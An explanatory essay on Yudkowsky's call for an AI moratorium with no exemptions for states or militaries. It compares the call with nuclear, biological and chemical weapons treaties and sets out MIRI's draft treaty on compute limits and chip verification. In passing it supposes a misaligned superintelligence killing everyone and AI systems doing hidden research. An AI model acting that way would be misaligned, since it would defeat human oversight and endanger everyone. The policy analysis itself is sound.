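# A Moratorium on Advanced AI With No Exemptions for Governments and Militaries

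## What the 2023 TIME essay proposed, and why it included governments

A moratorium on advanced AI is a ban on building more powerful artificial intelligence, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for one, an open letter from March 2023, asked AI companies to stop for six months. On 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter version in an essay for TIME. It would have no end date and would bind every country, including its military. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He expected that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it under present conditions.

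The ban would apply to large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) writes that engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, and that an optimisation algorithm then adjusts them over months as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

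By 2025 the largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model took months to train on them, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. That page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that year, performs about 990 trillion FLOP a second, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same supplement. A hundred thousand of them running at full speed for ninety days would perform roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model.

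### The six-month letter

Yudkowsky was answering the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter that had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Soares. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", though Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how it would be verified. If the labs did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter therefore treats governments as enforcers. It does ask for a pause that includes "all key actors", but it has no rule about what a government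 may train for itself.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and said he respected the people who signed the letter calling for one. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His main concern was what happens after AI passes human intelligence, rather than the "human-competitive" AI that worried the signatories. He wrote in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long. He argued that researchers would have to succeed on the first real attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He would have backed a six-month pause as part of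 a plan for survival, but he knew of no such plan.

### What he proposed instead

The essay contains these demands:

- Governments ban new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely.
- They shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) and the large runs already under way.
- They set a compute ceiling and lower it over the years.
- Governments and militaries get no exceptions.
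- States conclude immediate multinational agreements, so that the banned work does not move elsewhere.
- They track all GPUs sold.
- If intelligence shows a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the members are willing to destroy it by airstrike, and they fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.
- Their diplomats say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

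Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling, but he explained that it has to fall because better training algorithms get more out of the same computation. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a run of half the size yields an equally capable model, so the ceiling must also halve to hold capability constant. By 2025, he and Soares also wanted to outlaw research into more efficient methods and to forbid anyone to hold more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

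Yudkowsky states the rule about governments twice in the essay, first as "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." This rules out exemptions by actor, which let certain parties do what others may not. An exemption by purpose lets anyone do an otherwise banned thing for a listed purpose. Yudkowsky considered only one exemption by purpose. With "infinite freedom to write laws", he wrote, he might allow AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that developers kept internet text out of the training data and stopped before the systems began to talk or plan. If this exemption complicated matters even remotely, he would drop it and shut everything down.

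The exception for biology models would probably complicate matters, because somebody would have to inspect the training data and judge when a model had started to plan. But its conditions concern what the system learns and can do, so a military hospital would have to meet them just as a drug company would. MIRI's later draft treaty also leaves room for exemptions by purpose, including medical technology.

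### Why the ban had to include states

The version below lays out Yudkowsky's case for binding governments step by step, which he did not do himself, and separates what he wrote in TIME from what a reader has to supply.

1. Nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman AI care about human life, so one built with anything like present methods would most likely kill everyone. (In the essay.)
2. The danger comes from the system, whoever owns it. Yudkowsky called superintelligence a technology "which can have no true owner" and which would kill people in the US and China alike. (In the essay. That a defence ministry's laboratory is therefore as dangerous as a company's is an inference, though a short one.)
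3. A laboratory could pass the point of danger unawares. (In the essay.) A government therefore cannot make an exempt programme safe by promising to stop in time. (Reconstruction.)
4. If the policy starts in the US, China must be able to see that the US "is not seeking an advantage". (In the essay.) An exempt Pentagon programme would look like just such an attempt, and China would have reason to start its own. (Reconstruction.)
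5. An exempt programme would attract the chips and researchers that the ban had shut out of companies. (Reconstruction. The nearest thing in the essay is the demand for agreements to stop banned work from moving elsewhere, which seems to mean other countries.)

In the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the second step more explicit. They argue that no country becomes safe by being the most virtuous or the fastest, because a superintelligence will not simply do what its makers wanted. They also discuss secret programmes run by governments that have promised not to have one. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they write that the most likely breaches of a ban would come from governments that see home-grown superintelligence as a strategic asset, or that dismiss superintelligence as a mirage that distracts them from profitable new AI tools.

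They would try persuasion first, because a leader who expects to die of the technology has no motive to build it in secret. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, cites North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired them at an enemy. But North Korea did build the weapons, because they are useful to own even if they go unused, and a state that thought of superintelligence in the same way would build that too. The comparison supports their case only if leaders believe that building superintelligence would itself be fatal.

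### If the risk is 10 per cent

Many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, well below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), begins with the question of what governments should do if the lower figure is right.

There are decent reasons for the lower figure. Kraus says the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI (give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would overpower humanity, and what society will do before superhuman AI arrives. For example, companies might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not show why that would suddenly stop working. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of what they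 say but also finds that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Kraus adds that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

The point about China holds however dangerous advanced AI is, because a state that gives up a valuable technology wants to know that its rival has given it up too. The worry about chips and researchers also holds, since it depends only on one legal employer remaining.

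The claim that ownership makes no difference is harder to defend. If every attempt to build superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a state laboratory is as dangerous as a private one, and exempting several states may multiply the danger. Five independent attempts would carry a combined risk of about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). The attempts would not be independent, because if alignment is easy for one laboratory it is probably easier for all of them, so the true figure would lie between 10 and 41 per cent. But suppose 10 per cent is an average, and a well-guarded laboratory with patient staff runs a much smaller risk than a careless one. Kraus says that tighter security and closer attention to warning signs would make an AI takeover harder. A government could then argue that its own programme deserves an exemption because it is more careful than the others. Whether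 that argument works depends on how much care can reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

The lower figure most weakens the expectation that states will comply out of fear. At 10 per cent, the builder has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, perhaps with control of an obedient superintelligence that would make it very powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that some state might be reckless enough to gamble if the odds were 95 per cent for great wealth and power and 5 per cent for death. Odds of 90 to 10 are not far from that. A lower estimate therefore leaves most of the case for including governments intact, and strengthens it in one respect, since other states would have good reason to fear whoever won. But it also makes cheating far more tempting, so a treaty would need much better inspection than if fear kept states from building the technology.

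### Airstrikes and nuclear powers

The demand about bombing data centres drew the most anger. Some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. In a note of 31 March 2023, which now accompanies the reposted TIME text, he denied this and said that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. He wanted the allies to say so well in advance, because he blamed unclear commitments for the start of both world wars. In a note the day before, he had defended his bluntness about force, arguing that all law ultimately rests on it and that people who propose a treaty should be honest about the force it may require.

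Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. But he thought the plan would be impossible without that option, because a worldwide moratorium would otherwise have to wait for every government to volunteer.

Critics replied that such a threat could itself start a war. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the 2025 book, says the enforcement plan has "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to militarised international bodies that would keep the world on a "permanent wartime footing". Other critics asked what would happen if China gave the US six months to dismantle OpenAI or see its data centres bombed. They argued that American leaders would almost certainly refuse, both because they would suspect a bluff and because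 giving in would invite another ultimatum. The US might well speed up its AI work and move it somewhere harder to hit. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

How persuasive this is depends heavily on the premise. Let *p* be the chance that a finished data centre leads to extinction, *q* the chance that a strike on it sets off a full nuclear exchange, and *d* the share of humanity that the exchange would kill. If the strike works and nobody rebuilds elsewhere, it reduces expected deaths when *q* × *d* is less than *p*. If *p* is close to 1, as Yudkowsky believes, nearly any strike meets this condition. If *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is one half, *q* must be below 20 per cent. But the experts' 10 per cent covers all future AI, and a single data centre accounts for only part of it. If it accounts for 1 percentage point, *q* must be below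 2 per cent, and it is hard to believe that bombing a nuclear power would carry so little risk. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept more risk, but will still want to know what the strike achieves.

Defenders of the proposal say that this skips the steps that would come before a strike. A treaty would come first, and most smaller states would probably join once the great powers had signed. States that refused would face diplomacy and then economic sanctions. The book describes a similar sequence for a nuclear-armed holdout. The other powers explain that the data centre frightens them, ask the holdout not to build it, and offer it membership with the same rights and duties as everyone else. They turn to sabotage or conventional bombing only after that. Some critics accept the early stages but argue that a world alarmed enough to risk nuclear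 war over AI could also cut off a holdout's chips and spend enormous sums on safety research, both of which would reduce the need for a strike.

Countries have attacked facilities before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, though historians dispute how much the raid achieved. Defenders also cited Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither attack led to a wider war. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025.

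None of the three targets had nuclear weapons, and in each case the attacker did. The raids are fair evidence that states will bomb a half-built facility in a weaker country and get away with it. They provide very little evidence about Russia, Yudkowsky's own example of a holdout, and even less about the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build superintelligence. A ban on their military programmes would have to depend mainly on their consent and on inspections that each trusted.

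## How nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties treat states and militaries

Yudkowsky's demand that a ban cover governments and militaries is normal in arms control. A weapons treaty is a promise that states make about their own armed forces, so it would be pointless if it left them out. A treaty may make narrower exceptions, such as letting a privileged group of states keep the weapon, letting every state hold a small quantity, or letting every state work with the weapon for a purpose such as defence. Only the first exempts some states but not others. Yudkowsky's plan makes an exception of the second kind, since anyone may train a model below the compute ceiling.

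The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) exempts five states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 exempt no state from their bans, which makes them the closest precedents for the moratorium Yudkowsky wants.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states get them, but it does not stop them from building more. Article II forbids every other member to make or acquire any. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards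 nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

The treaty's inspection rules are unequal too. Article III requires only the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have signed voluntary agreements instead, and each chooses which of its civilian sites to offer for inspection. The preamble to the UK government's (2018) agreement with the IAEA notes that the non-nuclear states have undertaken to accept safeguards, which the treaty does not require of Britain. The other members cannot end this privilege on their own, because Article VIII gives each of the five a veto over amendments.

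The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states accepted this partly because it kept their neighbours from getting the bomb, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. That record is some evidence against the claim that arms control works only between equals. But none of the five recognised nuclear states has disarmed, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 1998 Indian officials defended their country's tests by calling the treaty's two classes of state "nuclear apartheid". North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

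An AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the United States and China, and perhaps a few others, keep training advanced AI while everyone else stopped. The world has survived having nine nuclear powers because countries can own nuclear weapons without using them. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence kills everyone once somebody builds it, cutting the number of builders from thirty to five would only delay the disaster.

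### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

Non-nuclear states also have a military exemption, in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, a training course from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes it as covering material for "non-peaceful activities". The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, and the usual example is a submarine reactor. Paragraph 14 refers only to a "non-proscribed military activity" and does not mention submarines.

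FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the procedure:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that none of it will go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material.
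3. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedure and reporting, but not "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore know how much material the state has removed from inspection, but they have to rely on the state's account of what happens to it. The core of an American or British submarine reactor holds hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating with the agency over arrangements of this kind.

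An AI treaty could easily end up with a loophole like paragraph 14. A defence ministry might agree not to train new models but ask to take some chips out of monitoring so that it could run existing models on a secret network. Inspectors would know how many chips had been removed, but chips that can run a model can usually train one too. This loophole would be harder to police than the nuclear one, because a chip looks the same after an illegal training run, while uranium that a state has put into a bomb is missing when the agency asks for it back.

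### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty obliged it to. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defence, such as vaccines. He extended the decision to toxins the following February, and the army then destroyed its stocks. The country gave up little, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials had reason to discourage a weapon that much poorer countries could afford.

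The convention on biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from an attack, justifies both the type and the amount. They also give up any weapon or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. These rules bind every member equally, but an army may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention sets no limit in grams, so each government decides for itself how much its defensive research needs.

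The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under Article V, members with doubts about compliance consult one another. Under Article VI, they can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, each have a veto. So although the convention formally exempts no state, these five have a good chance of blocking an investigation into themselves.

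The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued to develop biological weapons. About two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat also developed weapons for the military, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height it employed some 30,000 people at several dozen sites, and estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including the defence ministry's own laboratories, run to about 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was meant to produce roughly 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came. Many of these figures come from defectors and are hard to check, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme was enormous.

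Outsiders had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme's existence. Russia then agreed to further visits but never opened its military laboratories to visitors, and the visits stopped a few years later.

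Nixon's decision had done little to reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The United States had in fact stopped, but the convention gave it no way to prove this to a rival, and it had no other. China might also disbelieve an American pause in AI that it could not inspect. Cheating on an AI pause would also take far less time. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for about fifteen years, while a leading AI model takes months to train.

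### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds all its members equally, and it adds inspections. Members commit never to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, publishes the convention's text and carries out the inspections. Members must declare their weapons and factories within thirty days of joining, then let inspectors into every place where they store, make or destroy chemical weapons, which in practice includes military bases.

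The OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons by 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition. Two great powers had owned nearly all of it. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The four countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, none of them a great power. The United States finished sixteen years after the original deadline. Even so, this is the best evidence that powerful states will let foreign inspectors into their bases and give up a whole class of weapon under the same rules as everyone else.

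The exemptions go by purpose and quantity. Members may use toxic chemicals for peaceful work, for protection against chemical weapons, for law enforcement, and for military purposes that do not depend on the chemicals being toxic. Stricter rules cover Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous agents, which includes sarin and VX. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these limits:

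- A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It makes them at a single small facility, open to inspectors, in which no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres.
- One further facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it, but this does not cover protective work.

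The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each state up to a tonne of nerve agent for research and other permitted purposes. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so a tonne contains 100 million lethal doses in theory. The allowance is still safe enough, because an army that wanted to fight with chemical weapons would need to make far more and load it into shells. A compute ceiling also assumes that small amounts are tolerable, but nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, and a single run above the ceiling could cause the harm the ceiling is meant to prevent. Any allowance for military research above the ceiling, however small, would therefore be much riskier than the chemical one.

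### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Any member may demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

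No member has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred to ask the OPCW for other kinds of mission, such as technical help after an attack on their own soil. One likely reason is that the accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies. Another is that a search that found nothing would appear to clear the suspect. In May 2025, 51 members had yet to name the airports or border crossings that inspectors should use, which is part of the paperwork for a quick visit.

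### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, nearly led to an American bombing campaign. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and the declared chemicals it shipped abroad in 2014 were also destroyed. But the declaration was false, and OPCW investigators have attributed several later attacks to Syrian government forces. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias reports the latest such finding, that an air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of toxic gas on Kafr Zeita in October 2016 and injured 35 people.

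Inspectors made real progress only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Of the 26 gaps the OPCW had found in Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved in May 2026. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that month, some of the type that struck Ghouta. By September the new authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

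Even a government that cooperates with inspectors can lose track of what is on its own military bases. Former weapons experts told OPCW inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked Syria's new authorities to keep them there. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them in December and that they had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard.

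Russia is a harder case because it is far more powerful. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They survived, but the discarded poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals".

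The poison used in Salisbury would have fitted in a perfume bottle, so counting 40,000 tonnes of old munitions could not have ruled it out. The OPCW also has less power outside Syria. Its members have given it a mandate to identify who carried out chemical attacks there, but Arias says that extending this to any other country would take a new decision by the members. OPCW laboratories have confirmed a riot-control agent in samples from battlefields in Ukraine. The convention bans the use of such agents as a method of warfare, but the OPCW has no mandate to identify who used this one. Syria has faced much more scrutiny than Russia, although the convention binds both in the same words.

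### How Yudkowsky's proposal compares

| | Exempt states | What others may still do | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1968) | Five | Civil nuclear power; non-explosive military uses | IAEA, compulsory only for non-nuclear states | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological (1972) | None | Protective and peaceful work, with no set quantity | No inspectorate; Security Council may investigate | Secret Soviet programme, admitted in 1992 |
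| Chemical (1993) | None | Protective and peaceful work, with at most one tonne of Schedule 1 agents; law enforcement | OPCW, including at military sites | 72,304 tonnes destroyed; hidden weapons in Syria; Novichok attacks |
| Yudkowsky's AI ban (2023) | None | Training below a falling ceiling; possibly biology models | No inspectorate named; GPU tracking and intelligence | No state has adopted it |

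The proposal's terms most resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but AI differs from chemical weapons in ways that make a ban harder. Sarin has no commercial market, and the convention lets chemical companies keep making nearly everything they sell. A ban on training would stop AI companies from developing their main product. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would keep today's AI in use, but it concedes that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

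Militaries would also lose more by giving up advanced AI than they did by giving up biological and chemical weapons. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had better ones, and chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. An army that expects the next AI model to find targets faster or break into enemy networks will keep wanting it. In that respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed to give up.

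Inspectors can watch a chemical shell go into a furnace and know that it is gone, but they could not be sure that a trained model had been deleted, because it is a computer file that its owner can copy in minutes and hide on a few disks. The AI that Yudkowsky most wants to prevent also does not exist yet, so there is no stockpile of it to count. Inspectors would have to count chips instead, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

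## A draft treaty that would bind state programmes, and how compliance would be checked

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that relies on counting chips. A conference version appeared in July 2026. The treaty would begin as a deal between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

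Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". It must also stop everyone within its borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model above the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A defence ministry that did this could not excuse itself by saying the model was for logistics.

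### The limits on training and chips

The same limits apply to armies and companies:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must first submit the code and data for review.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Anyone who gives further training to a model that predates the treaty must stop at 10^23 FLOP.
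- More than 16 H100-equivalents may sit together only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The drafters set the ceiling low to leave a wide margin for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which name a ceiling. MIRI's is the lowest, and the other three range from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

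The training limits and the chip limit work together. An H100 never reaches its full speed in real training, so suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. Sixteen chips then do 6.4 × 10^15 a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10^24 in a hundred times as long, or about five years. Larger clusters get there much faster:

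| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The drafters assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days, and two years for sixteen chips. On either assumption, somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster would have to run it continuously for years to exceed the ceiling, while somebody with a thousand hidden chips could exceed it in weeks.

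### What a military may still do

Article VII, paragraph 5, is the only provision that treats sensitive state facilities differently. It lets inspectors adapt their methods to a site's importance for national security, for example by relying more on automated checks and giving foreigners less physical access. According to the drafters' notes, armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring their data centres, some of which exceed the 16-chip limit but do work unrelated to AI. The notes say that somebody must still verify what those centres do, and that other parties may find the different treatment unfair.

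No article lists permitted military uses, so they must be inferred from the general rules. An army may keep running existing models on monitored chips, and the draft does not restrict what it uses them for, whether selecting targets or scheduling repairs. It may also train small models freely. To train a medium-sized one, the Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's signature, and the People's Liberation Army would need an American inspector's. An army could also request an exemption based on a model's purpose. The treaty's technical body may authorise training runs above the ceiling for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects.

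The draft treaty is stricter on military use than nuclear safeguards, which exempt submarine fuel from inspection altogether. Military AI chips would stay under verification, and the military would have to switch them off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

### Why the draft also restricts research

The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run of 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). A small laboratory with sixteen chips could then train a model as capable as the ones the treaty now bans in 18 days, without exceeding any limit on computation. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

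Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across distant sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

Chip controls alone would not stop the restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips. If it tried its new method in a declared run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would notice, because such runs may use only techniques on an approved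 list.

A partly successful research ban would still provide extra time. In a reply to critics who say that countries would cheat, MIRI's governance team guesses that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work. Efficiency would then triple every three years, and the 4.2 years would become nearly thirteen.

That guess assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect, and an AI researcher is much easier to copy and hide than a human one. Letting armies run existing models is also riskier if those models can do research. In August 2025 the drafters wrote that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance AI much merely by running, but that is harder to say of the models of late 2026. A military data centre running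 them could do restricted research without starting a training run, and the drafters admit that checking for this might become impossible if AI kept improving before a treaty came into force.

### How a state's own programme would be checked

The checks start with hardware and then widen to whatever a government has left off its declaration:

1. Each party has 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, gather them in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. In the drafters' timetable, monitoring of clusters above 10,000 begins on the first day, but the hunt for the smallest ones lasts two years.
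2. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so there are few factories to watch.
3. At declared sites, inspectors use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips are doing. They may also rerun some of the work that an operator has declared, to see whether the results match.
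4. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. The parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of monitoring, and the United States and China each run a separate verification effort.
5. If credible evidence points to a particular site, the treaty's Executive Council may order a challenge inspection, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

A secret programme also needs experts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI or its chips, few enough for other governments to check that they are not working on covert national projects. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. Whistleblowers and their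 families would get asylum.

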